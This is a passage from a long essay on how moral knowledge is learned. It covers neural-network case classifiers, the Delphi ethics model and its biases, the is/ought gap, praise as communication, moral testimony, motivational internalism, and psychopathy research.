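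The Aristotelian view counts against programming a machine with a list of moral rules, but if anything it supports training one on cases, since Aristotle thought that people also learn from particulars. But he also thought that a virtuous person feels and wants the right things as well as noticing them, and a network could sort cases correctly without feeling or wanting the right things.

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws heavily on neuroscience, thinks that brains store moral knowledge much as these networks store what they learn. In *Rules*, he begins with evidence that people can manage without rules. An aunt in his family lost the ability to form or understand sentences after a stroke, but she still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly. Chimpanzees, which have no language, punish a juvenile that steals food from an infant. Nobody becomes a good basketball player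 by memorising instructions, because the game moves too fast for anyone to look up the relevant one.

These examples count against rules that people consciously consult, but not against the unspoken rules that Mikhail proposes, which could survive the loss of speech. Churchland's aunt had a lifetime of conversation before her stroke, so her case shows at most that a person can keep using moral knowledge without language, not that she could have acquired it without language.

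In Churchland's alternative account, a group of neurons represents what a person is seeing or thinking about through its pattern of activity levels. Each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so three neurons give a three-dimensional space. Learning changes the connections between neurons so that the points for situations that call for the same response move closer together, and the points for situations that call for different responses move apart. After enough experience, the points form clusters. The middle of each cluster is a prototype, such as a typical act of bullying or a typical kindness, and a person recognises a new act by the prototype nearest to its point.

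This offers a mechanism for the proposal that people judge by similarity. It also explains how a learner discovers which similarities matter, since learning reshapes the space until cases that are alike in useful ways are close together. The prototypes need not match any rule the learner could state.

In 2000 another philosopher, Andy Clark, published *Making Moral Space*, a reply to Churchland. He liked the picture of moral knowledge as a learned space but thought Churchland had undervalued language. For Clark, people use moral talk to work problems out together, not just to give a crude summary of what each brain already knows. Suppose two parents disagree about whether their son's joke about his sister was cruel. The father says she was laughing too. The mother says she laughed because everyone was looking at her. In one sentence, the mother has pointed out a feature he had missed, and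 he may see similar jokes differently from then on. A learner given only cases and verdicts would need many examples to find that feature, and might never find it.

### Jack, Jill and 24 hidden units

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who builds such networks, applied this suggestion in *Moral case classification and the nonlocality of reasons* (2013). The paper describes a small network that classifies cases of killing and letting die, such as Jill killing Jack in self-defence, as permissible or impermissible. The network has codes for two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. It receives each case one phrase at a time through eight input units. These feed 24 hidden units, which combine the information and pass it to a single output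 unit. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden units' previous state, so that the network can relate each phrase to the ones before it. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

Hidden units let the effect of one input depend on another. The network needs this to learn, for example, that pleasure makes a walk better but makes cruelty worse. Without hidden units, the inputs would feed straight into the output, and the network could only add up fixed weights.

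Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned far better when he gave it a target verdict at each stage of a case instead of only at the end. Some networks that couldn't learn from complete cases could learn this way. The method resembles the story about the promise, in which each new fact prompts a new verdict.

Guarini then looked at how the trained network represented the cases. Each case produces a pattern of activity across the 24 hidden units, which can be treated as a point in a 24-dimensional space. He used a standard technique to find the direction in which the points vary most. When he plotted all 326 cases, the permissible ones separated neatly from the impermissible ones along that direction. The training data didn't specify which cases resembled each other, so the network developed a measure of similarity as a by-product of learning the verdicts.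 Guarini notes that children also come to see moral similarities without much direct teaching.

One group of cases came from Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. Thomson imagines that you wake up and kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect him. She argues that if you may walk away, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The network classified one such killing as impermissible, but on a measure of distance that accounts for each cluster's spread, the case was closer to the permissible ones. Thomson's readers may notice something similar when her example makes them doubt a verdict they had been sure of.

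But the network couldn't act on that resemblance. In a 2006 paper on an earlier version of the network, Guarini argued that a system might classify many cases without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people *re*classify them. A person who feels torn between Thomson's two cases can ask whether the difference between killing and letting die matters here, and change her mind about one of them. The network's classification of a case changes only if somebody retrains it. Clark found much the same gap in Churchland's account.

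The results also favoured Dancy less than he might have hoped. Guarini thinks that flexible contributory principles describe the network well. Each feature always pushes the verdict in the same direction, but how strongly it pushes depends on the other features. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he works with similar networks and questions whether they support Dancy's particularism at all. However, a network can only display the patterns in the cases it receives, and Guarini chose these cases. If he had included more in which a feature pushes in the opposite direction, the network's behaviour might have fitted particularism better.

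The bigger limitation is that someone had already done much of the moral work by reducing each case to an actor, an action, a motive and a consequence, and removing everything irrelevant. Real situations don't come with these labels, and picking out what matters is the first ability Kilov and colleagues include in moral competence. It is also most of what Aristotelians mean by sensitivity. Language models at least start from ordinary prose, where the relevant details are mixed with irrelevant ones. As Stenseke points out, Guarini's network also only classifies, so it is far from being a moral agent.

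### Learning from what people do

In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), Don Howard and Ioan Muntean propose an artificial moral agent that would study data about human behaviour, find moral patterns in it, and develop stable dispositions that play the part of virtues. They reject building moral agents to follow rules, and say that their model illustrates particularism. Their earlier paper, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016), describes how the machine would learn to class actions as right, wrong or neutral and then, in a new situation, predict behaviour consistent with its training.

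They suggest producing the machine by "neuroevolution". A program creates many networks, tests how well each one fits the data, keeps the best, and makes slightly altered copies of them for the next round. Over many rounds, both the connections and the layout of the networks can improve. Nobody has to decide in advance how complicated the moral pattern is, because a network can grow new units if it needs them to fit the cases. Their worked example is deciding who should get a place in an overcrowded lifeboat.

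Their proposal is a strong version of the claim that morality can be learned, since it relies on no principles and no programmer's theory of ethics. But according to the 2016 paper, the data describe *typical* human behaviour. Most people walk past a beggar on most days, and a machine that learned this pattern perfectly would predict that people will walk past the next one. To learn whether people should walk past, it would need examples that somebody had labelled correctly.

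## What can correct a moral learner when people disagree about the answers?

Labeling examples correctly requires a way to find out which labels are wrong. In many subjects this is easy. A forecaster who predicts a dry afternoon can see whether it rains. A boy who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 can lay out seven rows of eight buttons and count them. A girl who says "I goed" hears everybody else say "went", and they can't all be mistaken, because their usage is what makes the word correct.

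| Subject | What shows a learner that she is wrong | Could everyone be wrong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's weather | The weather | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Counting or proof | Yes |
| Grammar | How other speakers talk | No |
| Morality | Unclear | It seems so |

If a whole society is wrong about morality, nothing like rain arrives to show it.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether morality has a ground truth. Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone believes. Others think moral claims express attitudes, and still others think they are all false. But a learner doesn't have to wait for this dispute to end. Philosophers also disagree about what numbers are, and children still learn to multiply because they have ways of catching their mistakes. So it is more useful to ask what could reveal a moral mistake.

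### Full marks for approving of slavery

Suppose someone trains a program on the moral verdicts of a society that accepts slavery, then tests it on 1,000 new cases. Fifty are questions about slavery, such as whether an owner may sell a child away from its mother or whether a neighbour must return a runaway. The program gives the society's answer every time and scores 100%, even though its 50 answers about slavery are wrong. An abolitionist who agrees with her neighbours about everything else would score 95%, so by this test she has learned less about morality than the program.

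Collecting more verdicts wouldn't correct a widely shared error, such as past approval of slavery. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) contrasts moral surveys with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging works when people make independent errors, because the high guesses cancel out the low ones. If 800 people are each typically wrong by 80 pounds, the average should be off by only about 80/√800, or 3 pounds. But if they all guess from a drawing that makes the ox look 100 pounds too light, the average will be about 100 pounds too low, however many people guess.

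The underlying problem is usually called the gap between "is" and "ought". Facts about what people do or approve of don't by themselves imply anything about what they should do or approve of. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the example of someone who argues that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. Nobody would accept this argument, but a researcher who concludes that something is right because most people approve of it is making the same kind of inference.

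She could try to close the gap with the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people actually have. Kim and his co-authors reject this premise because most people cheat a little, and because whole societies have condoned slavery. Trainers can keep bad examples away from the machine, but then its standards come from the trainers' principles, not from observation. In one of their examples, a robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It learned this because somebody had picked well-behaved pedestrians, and on a crowded New York pavement it might have learned to jostle people instead.

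The objection is correct that moral conclusions don't follow logically from facts alone. But as Hume pointed out, tomorrow's weather doesn't follow logically from past weather either. A forecaster can manage without a valid argument because she can check her forecast against the next day's weather. The gap between "is" and "ought" is a problem for moral learning mainly because it is unclear what a moral learner could check her judgments against.

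Kim and colleagues would rather start from independently justified principles, such as respect for autonomy, and use observation only to find out whether an act meets them. This approach is sensible. If a principle forbids overriding people's choices, for example, a machine has to observe people to find out what they have chosen. But people disagree about principles at least as much as about cases, so the principles also need something to correct them.

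The same problem affects tests that score machines on moral dilemmas. Philosophers design dilemmas to make thoughtful people disagree, so there are no agreed answers to score against. A tester who uses the majority's answers measures how well the machine agrees with the majority.

### How did anyone find out?

Some people in slave-owning societies knew that slavery was wrong. Aristotle defended it in the fourth century BC, but he mentions opponents who thought it unjust. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against it. These opponents had no instrument for detecting right and wrong that their neighbours lacked, so they must have found the mistake, whether their own or their neighbours', in some other way.

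Much of the Germantown protest appeals to consistency. The settlers reminded their readers how frightened European travellers were of being captured at sea and sold in Turkey, and asked how selling Africans was any better. Abraham Lincoln argued similarly in a note from the 1850s that if lighter skin gives one man the right to enslave another, the slaveholder should expect to become the slave of the first paler man he meets.

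Arguments like these show that a person's views are inconsistent, but not which view to give up. A slaveholder could accept Lincoln's conclusion, or look for some other difference between himself and his slaves. Consistency also doesn't show that someone's values are good, since a person with terrible values can be perfectly consistent and decent people are often inconsistent.

New facts can correct some moral errors that consistency can't. Defenders of slavery made claims that anyone could check, such as that Africans were incapable of literature. In the 1770s, publishers doubted that Phillis Wheatley, a young enslaved woman in Boston, could have written her own poems, and eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had. But people can resist even well-supported facts when accepting them would cost them money. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, dismissed Wheatley's poems as beneath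 criticism.

Testimony from those harmed provides a different kind of evidence. Earlier accounts of moral learning relied on people imagining what an act is like for its victim, which they do badly when the victim is a stranger. Olaudah Equiano's 1789 autobiography described the hold of a slave ship to British readers who had never been near one, so they didn't have to guess what it was like.

The imaginary survey is also flawed because it left out the enslaved, as descriptions of a society that "accepts slavery" usually do. If the trainer had included them, much of the agreement in her data would have disappeared. A majority vote would usually still have gone against them, because in most slave societies the free outnumbered the enslaved. Their answers mattered as evidence of what slavery was like, and one reliable firsthand account can outweigh the opinions of many people who never experienced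 it.

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium combines these corrections. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and keeps revising whichever seems less secure until they fit. Someone who believes in equality but accepts slavery has to change one view or the other. One objection is that a person who starts with bad judgements may only make them consistent. Rawls partly answers this by counting only judgements that people make when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain. That would disqualify much of what slaveholders thought about slavery, without assuming in advance that they were wrong. It still doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same conclusions.

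The abolitionists argued from principles that many slaveholders already accepted, and they exposed false factual claims. A sceptic could reply that moral views just drift, and that any generation will think history has been moving towards the truth if it judges by its own views. But the abolitionists gave their opponents reasons to change their minds, which is more than a difference in taste, although it is a weaker form of correction than a forecaster gets from seeing whether it rained.

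The program from the slave society has some of what it would need to correct itself like this. In its data, the same people who accept slavery also say that it is wrong to kidnap a man, to beat him for refusing to work, or to sell his children. Slavery is an exception to all these judgments, and a program that preferred simple patterns might treat it as a possible mistake. But training rewards the program for matching the labels, so it learns the exception. To reject it, the program would have to give up some accuracy for the sake of coherence. It would also need to tell bad exceptions from good ones, such as the exception for self-defence in the rule against killing.

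### Ask Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi, a program of roughly this kind, on a public website. The preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the program. A visitor typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

Early press coverage was favorable. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reported that Delphi classed ignoring a phone call from your boss as wrong, but not if you were in a meeting. It also reported that Delphi was weak on illegal acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry.

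Visitors soon found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers out of Delphi, and within days the website added a disclaimer, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Other answers were just odd. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for your children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* noted that Delphi rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable.

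These results come from early language models, before chatbots were widely used. Delphi's creators later published a fuller and more cautious account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They trained an existing language model on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, made mainly by educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Human annotators accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers on 1,000 examples it hadn't seen. On the same material, they accepted 79.5% of the answers from GPT-4, which was given no examples to guide it.

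Delphi also generalised well. It reached 86.9% accuracy after training on a thousandth of the examples, which would be unlikely if the crowd's moral judgments had no pattern. Delphi's base model had already learned a great deal from text, though, so this doesn't show that a learner starting from scratch could learn morality from so few cases. In another test, the researchers added details to simple situations to make 259 new ones. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, but by the right amount only about three-quarters of the time.

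So Delphi was a good predictor of what these crowdworkers would say. Talat and colleagues, who criticised the 2021 version, think that is the most anyone could expect. Delphi was trained to give a high probability to whatever the annotator had written, so a perfect result would be equivalent to polling the same kind of people, at the same time, about the same sentence. Some of its answers weren't moral judgments. For example, it rated drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy, but that is unwise rather than immoral.

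Delphi's creators say they were describing people's judgements, not endorsing them. Talat and colleagues reply that a program can't give moral verdicts without prescribing something. I think whether a verdict prescribes anything depends on how it is worded, which both sides rather neglect.

 "Most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong" is a description, but Delphi's answers took the form "It's wrong".

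A test of Delphi for bias shows how easily claims about what is and what ought to be get mixed up. Jiang and her colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, the figure fell to 0.2%. They count every disagreement as bias, but "people from North Korea have the right to…" can also be read as a claim about the rights they actually have, and that claim may be false. Some of Delphi's apparent prejudice could come from this ambiguity.

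For this test, the researchers needed a standard that didn't come from Delphi's training data, so they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They assumed that everyone should have the rights it lists, which is a reasonable assumption but still a moral one.

The researchers then tried two ways of correcting Delphi. For the simpler one, they collected 78,131 queries from the public website, many about race and gender, and paid crowdworkers to fix the bad answers. As before, the answers came from crowdworkers, but this time the researchers chose the questions. Retraining with these corrections cut the disagreements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

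The more ambitious version borrows from Rawls. It combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The program rephrases a situation, breaks it into parts, collects a verdict on each piece from Delphi and from the rules, and then looks for conflicts. For example, Delphi might label "shooting a bear to save your child" wrong but not "defending your child by shooting a bear", although they describe the same act. The program chooses the verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts, weighting some conflicts more heavily than others.

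This improved accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged questions designed to make Delphi err, and reduced it by 2.0% on the ordinary test. The loss is hard to interpret because the ordinary test counts any departure from the crowd as an error. It would penalise a moral insight, such as the abolitionist's, as much as a blunder.

The combined system performs only half of reflective equilibrium, because it can overrule a rule in a particular case, but people have to decide whether the rule needs rewriting. Talat and colleagues see this as the main problem with the whole enterprise. They think that societies correct their morals through argument and dissent, and that a machine whose verdicts nobody can contest interferes with that process. They call such systems unsafe at any accuracy. That seems too strong for a system whose rules people can inspect and dispute, but it fairly describes the original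 website, which gave a verdict and no reasons.

### Praise as a message

Children get moral feedback as smiles, scoldings and "well done" rather than as labelled examples. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that people use praise and blame mainly to communicate, and that a learner who treats them as plain reward will go wrong. Psychologists have often assumed that praise and blame do work like any other reward, so that praise encourages an action much as a biscuit would.

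Suppose a girl hits her brother and her father scolds her, which is worth −1 to her. She then apologises, and he praises her warmly, which is worth +2. If she only wants the highest total, she should hit her brother again, because each round leaves her one point better off. Her father could prevent this by always making the scolding outweigh the praise, but parents don't calculate this. He expects her to understand that the hitting was wrong and the apology was right.

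In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested what kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Volunteers trained a virtual dog to reach a door by following a path and keeping out of the garden. They tended to reward the dog for each correct step, including steps back towards the path after a mistake. A dog that took each reward to mean "that was the right thing to do there" would learn the route, but one that only wanted rewards could keep collecting them by walking in circles. Across three sets of experiments, people's feedback suited a learner who treats it as a message much better than one who only tries to collect rewards.

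Teachers who can talk to a learner use more than praise. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one taught the other by sending messages. Teachers at first tended to describe what the learner should look for, then moved towards simple praise or criticism as the learner improved. Only 6% of the rounds contained a direct instruction. The game wasn't about morality, but this shift fits the way parents explain why hitting hurts and later need only give a disapproving look.

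Another weakness of plain reward is that it stops. In the simulations in *Value Internalization* (2024), an ordinary reward learner learned a task while a caregiver rewarded it, then unlearned the task once the rewards ended. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the learner build a model of what the caregiver would reward and keep using it after the caregiver has gone.

Ho's work supports the idea that moral learning involves a more specialised ability than learning which berries taste bad. Moral learners have to work out what other people mean, but so does a piano pupil when her teacher winces. This ability is therefore a feature of social learning in general rather than of moral learning in particular.

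Understanding praise correctly doesn't make it true, either. A child in a slaveholding family could understand her parents perfectly and learn that slavery is fine. But if she treats their praise as a message, she can at least wonder whether they are wrong, whereas a reward such as a biscuit contains no claim to question.

### Taking someone's word for it

A woman who wants to know whether a cleaning product is poisonous can ask a chemist and believe the answer. Nobody thinks less of her for not running the tests herself. Suppose she has always eaten meat, begins to wonder whether it is wrong, and asks a friend whose judgement she trusts. The friend says it is wrong, and she believes it without knowing why. The philosopher Alison Hills, who discusses a case like this, thinks something is missing even if the friend is right.

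The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that this is puzzling for moral realists. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and it usually makes sense to rely on people who know more.

One explanation for why it is odd to rely on moral experts is that they are hard to identify. Anyone can compare a forecaster's record with the weather. To check a moral adviser's record, the woman would have to use her own moral judgement, which is what she wanted help with. If this is the whole explanation, the oddness comes from the lack of independent correction, which is a real difference between learning ethics and learning chemistry.

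It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the oddness remains even when the adviser is reliable. If the friend had never been wrong about a moral question, it would be foolish to ignore her, but most people would still want the woman to find out *why* eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks this is because we want people to have moral understanding as well as moral knowledge. Someone with understanding can explain why an act is wrong and work out what to think about similar acts. By itself, a friend's word can pass on only the knowledge.

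We sometimes want the same thing in other subjects. A maths teacher isn't satisfied with a pupil who copies the right answer from a friend, though nobody minds if a diner lets the waiter add up the bill. In ethics, we nearly always treat people like the pupil. This reflects what we want from moral learners and doesn't show that they learn by an unusual process.

Relying on moral testimony is not always a failing, because testimony can correct a learner who has no other way of finding out that she is wrong. The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man in a shared house who can't see why the women there find certain applicants sexist. After a while he does well to take their word for it, since they have noticed things he keeps missing. Britons who believed Equiano before they fully understood what he was describing were also doing something right.

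Taking someone's word on a moral question, by itself, gives a learner little help with other questions. A woman who gave up meat on a friend's word can decide what to eat for dinner, but when she needs new shoes and sees that they are leather, she will have to ask her friend again.

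## Must a moral learner also care about what is right?

Suppose the woman's friend tells her that wearing leather is wrong too. She believes it, but buys the shoes anyway because they are comfortable. If she feels guilty, most people would say that she knew better and gave in. But she might feel nothing about this or anything else she believes is wrong. She could still learn to predict what her friend would say about fur, silk and honey, just as an atheist can learn which foods are kosher. It would be odd to call her a successful moral learner, but it is hard to say what she has failed to learn.

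### Does a moral judgement have to motivate?

Internalists think anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is moved to do it, at least a little. On this view, the woman has judged only that her friend disapproves of leather, not that leather is wrong. Externalists think the judgement and the motivation are separate. On their view, she has judged that leather is wrong but lacks a desire to act on it, so a moral education has to supply both the judgement and the desire.

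Everyday cases give internalists some support. If a man says that giving to famine relief is his duty but walks past every collecting tin and feels nothing, people doubt that he means it. The philosopher Michael Smith adds that good people's motives change when their judgements do. Someone who becomes convinced that she should vote for the other party usually soon wants to vote for it.

Externalists can explain this by saying that good people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that this is the wrong motive. A good father sits up with his sick son for the boy's sake, not because he wants to do the right thing and has concluded that this is it. That is true of the father, but the voter didn't know before dinner which party she should support, and wanting to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be, seems an admirable reason for listening.

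Depression is a harder case for internalists. A severely depressed man may believe that he should ring his mother, yet feel no motivation to do so. Many internalists therefore claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically healthy. This accounts for the depressed man, but it makes the view hard to test, because internalists can say that anyone who judges without caring is irrational or unwell.

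### Learning to enjoy doing right

Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practice, as builders and lyre players acquire their skills, so a child becomes just by doing just things. He raised the objection that she would seem to need to be just already to do them. He answered that a person can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because somebody told him what to write, without knowing grammar. Similarly, a child can share her cake because her mother is standing over her. To share as a just person does, she has to know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

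The first two conditions are close to the modern idea of competence, which requires acting for the right reasons. But Aristotle also cared about what the person enjoys. Someone who turns down a third slice of cake and resents it all evening has self-control, whereas a temperate person doesn't much mind. A good upbringing therefore has to change a child's likes and dislikes as well as her beliefs.

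It is less obvious how making a child share would make her like sharing. On the philosopher Myles Burnyeat's reading, practice lets her find out that sharing is enjoyable, as people find out about skiing by skiing. Or her parents' rewards may gradually make sharing feel good. But rewards can backfire. In a small experiment that Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2008, twenty-month-olds who had received a toy each time they helped an adult later helped less than those who had received only praise or nothing. All of them had practised helping, so practice alone doesn't determine what a child comes to want. Perhaps the toys taught some of the children to see helping as a way to get toys.

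When people learn to care about what is right, they end up wanting something new, which doesn't happen when they learn that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. But people also acquire tastes for coffee and opera by practice, so learning to care this way doesn't require a special moral kind of learning.

### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of guilt and empathy, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Psychopaths seem the obvious example of people who know right from wrong and don't care, but Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, thought they lacked the knowledge too. He compared them to colour-blind people, and wrote that one patient could "repeat the words and say glibly that he understands". In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris lists philosophers who have accepted something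 like this, including Smith and Prinz. This view helps internalists, who claim that moral judgements motivate, because a person who makes no real moral judgements can't be a counterexample.

Robert Blair's 1995 experiment seemed to confirm that psychopaths lack moral knowledge. Blair thought that children normally find others' distress unpleasant and so learn to regard the acts that cause it as bad. He predicted that psychopaths, who don't react this way, would see hitting as merely against the rules, like talking in class. He tested ten psychopaths and a comparison group on the moral/conventional distinction, using eight short stories set in a school.

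Dolan and Fullam (2010) used the same stories and list them in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. In the four moral stories, a child hits another, knocks another over, smashes the school piano, or takes somebody's bag. In the four conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher. The questions are much like those in Turiel's experiments and include whether the act would be OK if the teacher allowed it.

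Blair's psychopaths tended to blur the distinction between moral and conventional rules, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other men. But they blurred it in the opposite direction from the one he expected, treating talking in class, like hitting, as wrong whatever the teacher said. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) describes the usual explanation, which is that people without empathy fail to see suffering as a reason that no authority can cancel. That would explain why someone might say hitting is fine with the teacher's permission, but not why he would say talking is wrong even with permission.

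Sackris suggests that the men, who were all locked up in a treatment facility, wanted to seem especially moral. He also points out how little evidence there was. Only six of the ten failed to draw the distinction the way the comparison group did. Even if the ten had been a random sample of psychopaths, that result would be compatible with a true rate among psychopaths of anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

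Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made the test of moral judgment harder to fake. They required 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort acts into moral and conventional violations, so nobody could look good by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. A study of 109 people would detect a correlation of 0.3 about nine times in ten, so a strong link is unlikely, but the study could have missed a weak one. IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did help explain performance. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

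Sackris says that attempts to replicate Blair's result have all failed, which is slightly too strong. Dolan and Fullam tested 115 boys in custody, aged 13 to 18, and called their result a partial replication. Under the ordinary rules, boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished the two kinds of act as well as the others did. When the teacher gave permission, the high scorers distinguished them less well than boys with middling scores did. But the high scorers also tended to find both kinds of act more acceptable than low scorers did, which is nearly the reverse of what Blair's psychopaths said.

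Results on other moral tests are similar. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas like the trolley cases, and of 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning. It therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in answers and about 1% of the variation in reasoning. Even the larger figure may exaggerate the deficit, because the answer counted as unusual was sacrificing one person to save several, which many philosophers think is correct.

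The clearest sign of a gap in psychopaths' moral judgement is how they judge accidents. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that 20 psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harms more permissible than 25 other prisoners did. When someone hurts another person by accident, the intention is innocent and only the victim's suffering counts against the act. We would expect people who give that suffering less weight to judge accidents more leniently, though they could still agree with everyone else about assault.

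Psychopaths seem to know most of what other people know about right and wrong, with a few distortions where the knowledge depends on sympathy. Their behaviour suggests that they differ more in how they act on that knowledge. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students about sacrificial dilemmas. Psychopathic traits predicted whether students said they would sacrifice someone, but not whether they judged it acceptable. But the students were only imagining what they would do, and *Beyond Trolleyology* found that judgments may differ too. It asked American online workers either whether they found an action acceptable themselves or whether society would. Psychopathic traits appeared to affect both their personal standards and their understanding of society's.

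Internalists can still say that psychopaths only know which acts *other people* call wrong. A forced choice between hitting and talking can't rule this out, because the woman in the shoe shop could pass such a test on leather and honey. But internalists who reply this way concede that somebody can learn to sort acts almost perfectly without caring about any of them. Whether to call that ability moral knowledge is then partly a question about words. In teaching morality, a student's correct answers are poor evidence that the student cares about what is right.

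### Where does concern come from?

Sackris doubts that anybody could lack moral concern while the rest of the mind works normally. He argues that moral judgement uses the same general processes as other judgement, so there is no specifically moral part that could fail. If psychopaths' emotions were too weak to move them morally, they should also have trouble choosing lunch. But a general process can work perfectly and still lack one of its inputs. In 1997 Blair and three colleagues measured changes in people's skin conductance as they looked at pictures. The 18 psychopaths reacted less than other men did to crying faces, but just as much to a snake, a shark's mouth and an angry face. People like this could learn to want and avoid many things while learning little from another person's distress.

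Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks such inputs are inborn. In his account, most of the brain starts out with almost no knowledge and learns by general methods. Older parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the drives that make some things worth pursuing. Hunger is one such drive. Byrnes thinks others are specifically social, making it pleasant to be liked and unpleasant to think of a friend in pain. On this view, a child with no social drives could become very clever without ever becoming kind.

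Byrnes has to explain how an inborn circuit could tell that a friend is in pain. The girl's knowledge of her friend is in the part of the brain that learned it, in a form no gene could anticipate. He suggests that the inborn circuits first react to crude signs, such as a cry or a face, and that the learning part of the brain comes to predict those reactions. When the girl thinks about her friend falling off a wall, she briefly has a faint version of the reaction she would have to falling herself, and the inborn circuits respond to that. This is a sketch of how such a drive could work, and its circuits remain largely hypothetical.

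Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed an alternative called shard theory in 2022. They argued that genes can't specify anything as complicated as honesty or loyalty. In their view, people are born with a set of crude rewards, such as sweetness and warmth, and values grow out of these through experience. A toddler who enjoys juice becomes more likely to repeat whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and develops a small bundle of habits, a "shard", that steers her towards juice whenever there is some around. If playing with a certain boy keeps turning out well, she acquires a shard that steers her towards him and away from whatever hurts him. Because this shard is about the boy rather than the reward, it may keep steering her this way even when protecting him brings her nothing.

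The two views agree more than their supporters' arguments suggest. In both, general learning builds adult values on simple inborn foundations, but they differ over how much of those foundations concerns other people. A child whose only rewards were sweetness and warmth might come to value other people only as reliable sources of these. Shard theory probably has to include some social rewards, such as pleasure at a smile, to explain why most people care about each other, and including them brings it closer to Byrnes's view.

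Heyes would go further, since she thinks even the immediate, bodily reaction to another person's feelings is learned. Besides the experiments on newborns' crying, she relies on one from 1982 in which volunteers played a game that made them grimace when they saw someone smile, and smile when they saw someone grimace. Afterwards, their face muscles were more likely than other people's to respond to a smile with the beginnings of a grimace. This change took only 16 trials, and the experimenters didn't reward the new response. If empathy can be reversed so quickly, it looks more like a learned association than an instinct. But experience can modify inborn reactions too, so the ease of changing a response doesn't show where it came from.

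Nichols's encyclopedia entry reports that newborns cried more at another newborn's cry than at a computer-made cry or equally loud white noise, which makes their reaction look less like a general dislike of noise. Other laboratories have repeated the result. Heyes could answer that another baby's cry also sounds more like the baby's own than the other sounds do. Nichols also reports that six-month-olds who saw another infant start to cry seldom became upset themselves. More often they leaned towards the other baby, gestured, or touched it, with serious expressions. This looks like interest in the other baby and not just discomfort, though they could have learned it by six months.

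Twin studies suggest that genes influence how callous a child is. In a 2005 study of seven-year-olds in England and Wales by Essi Viding, Blair and two colleagues, genetic differences accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between extremely callous children and the rest. This doesn't show that the genes build a drive to care about people, because they might instead affect learning more generally. Blair has since argued that care-based morality depends on the brain's systems for learning from reinforcement, and that these work poorly in psychopathy. A child with this problem might be slow to learn from other people's distress or from her own pain. But that fits badly with the men who reacted normally to the snake and the shark, so it remains unclear whether psychopaths' deficit is specifically social.

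### Helping when it costs more

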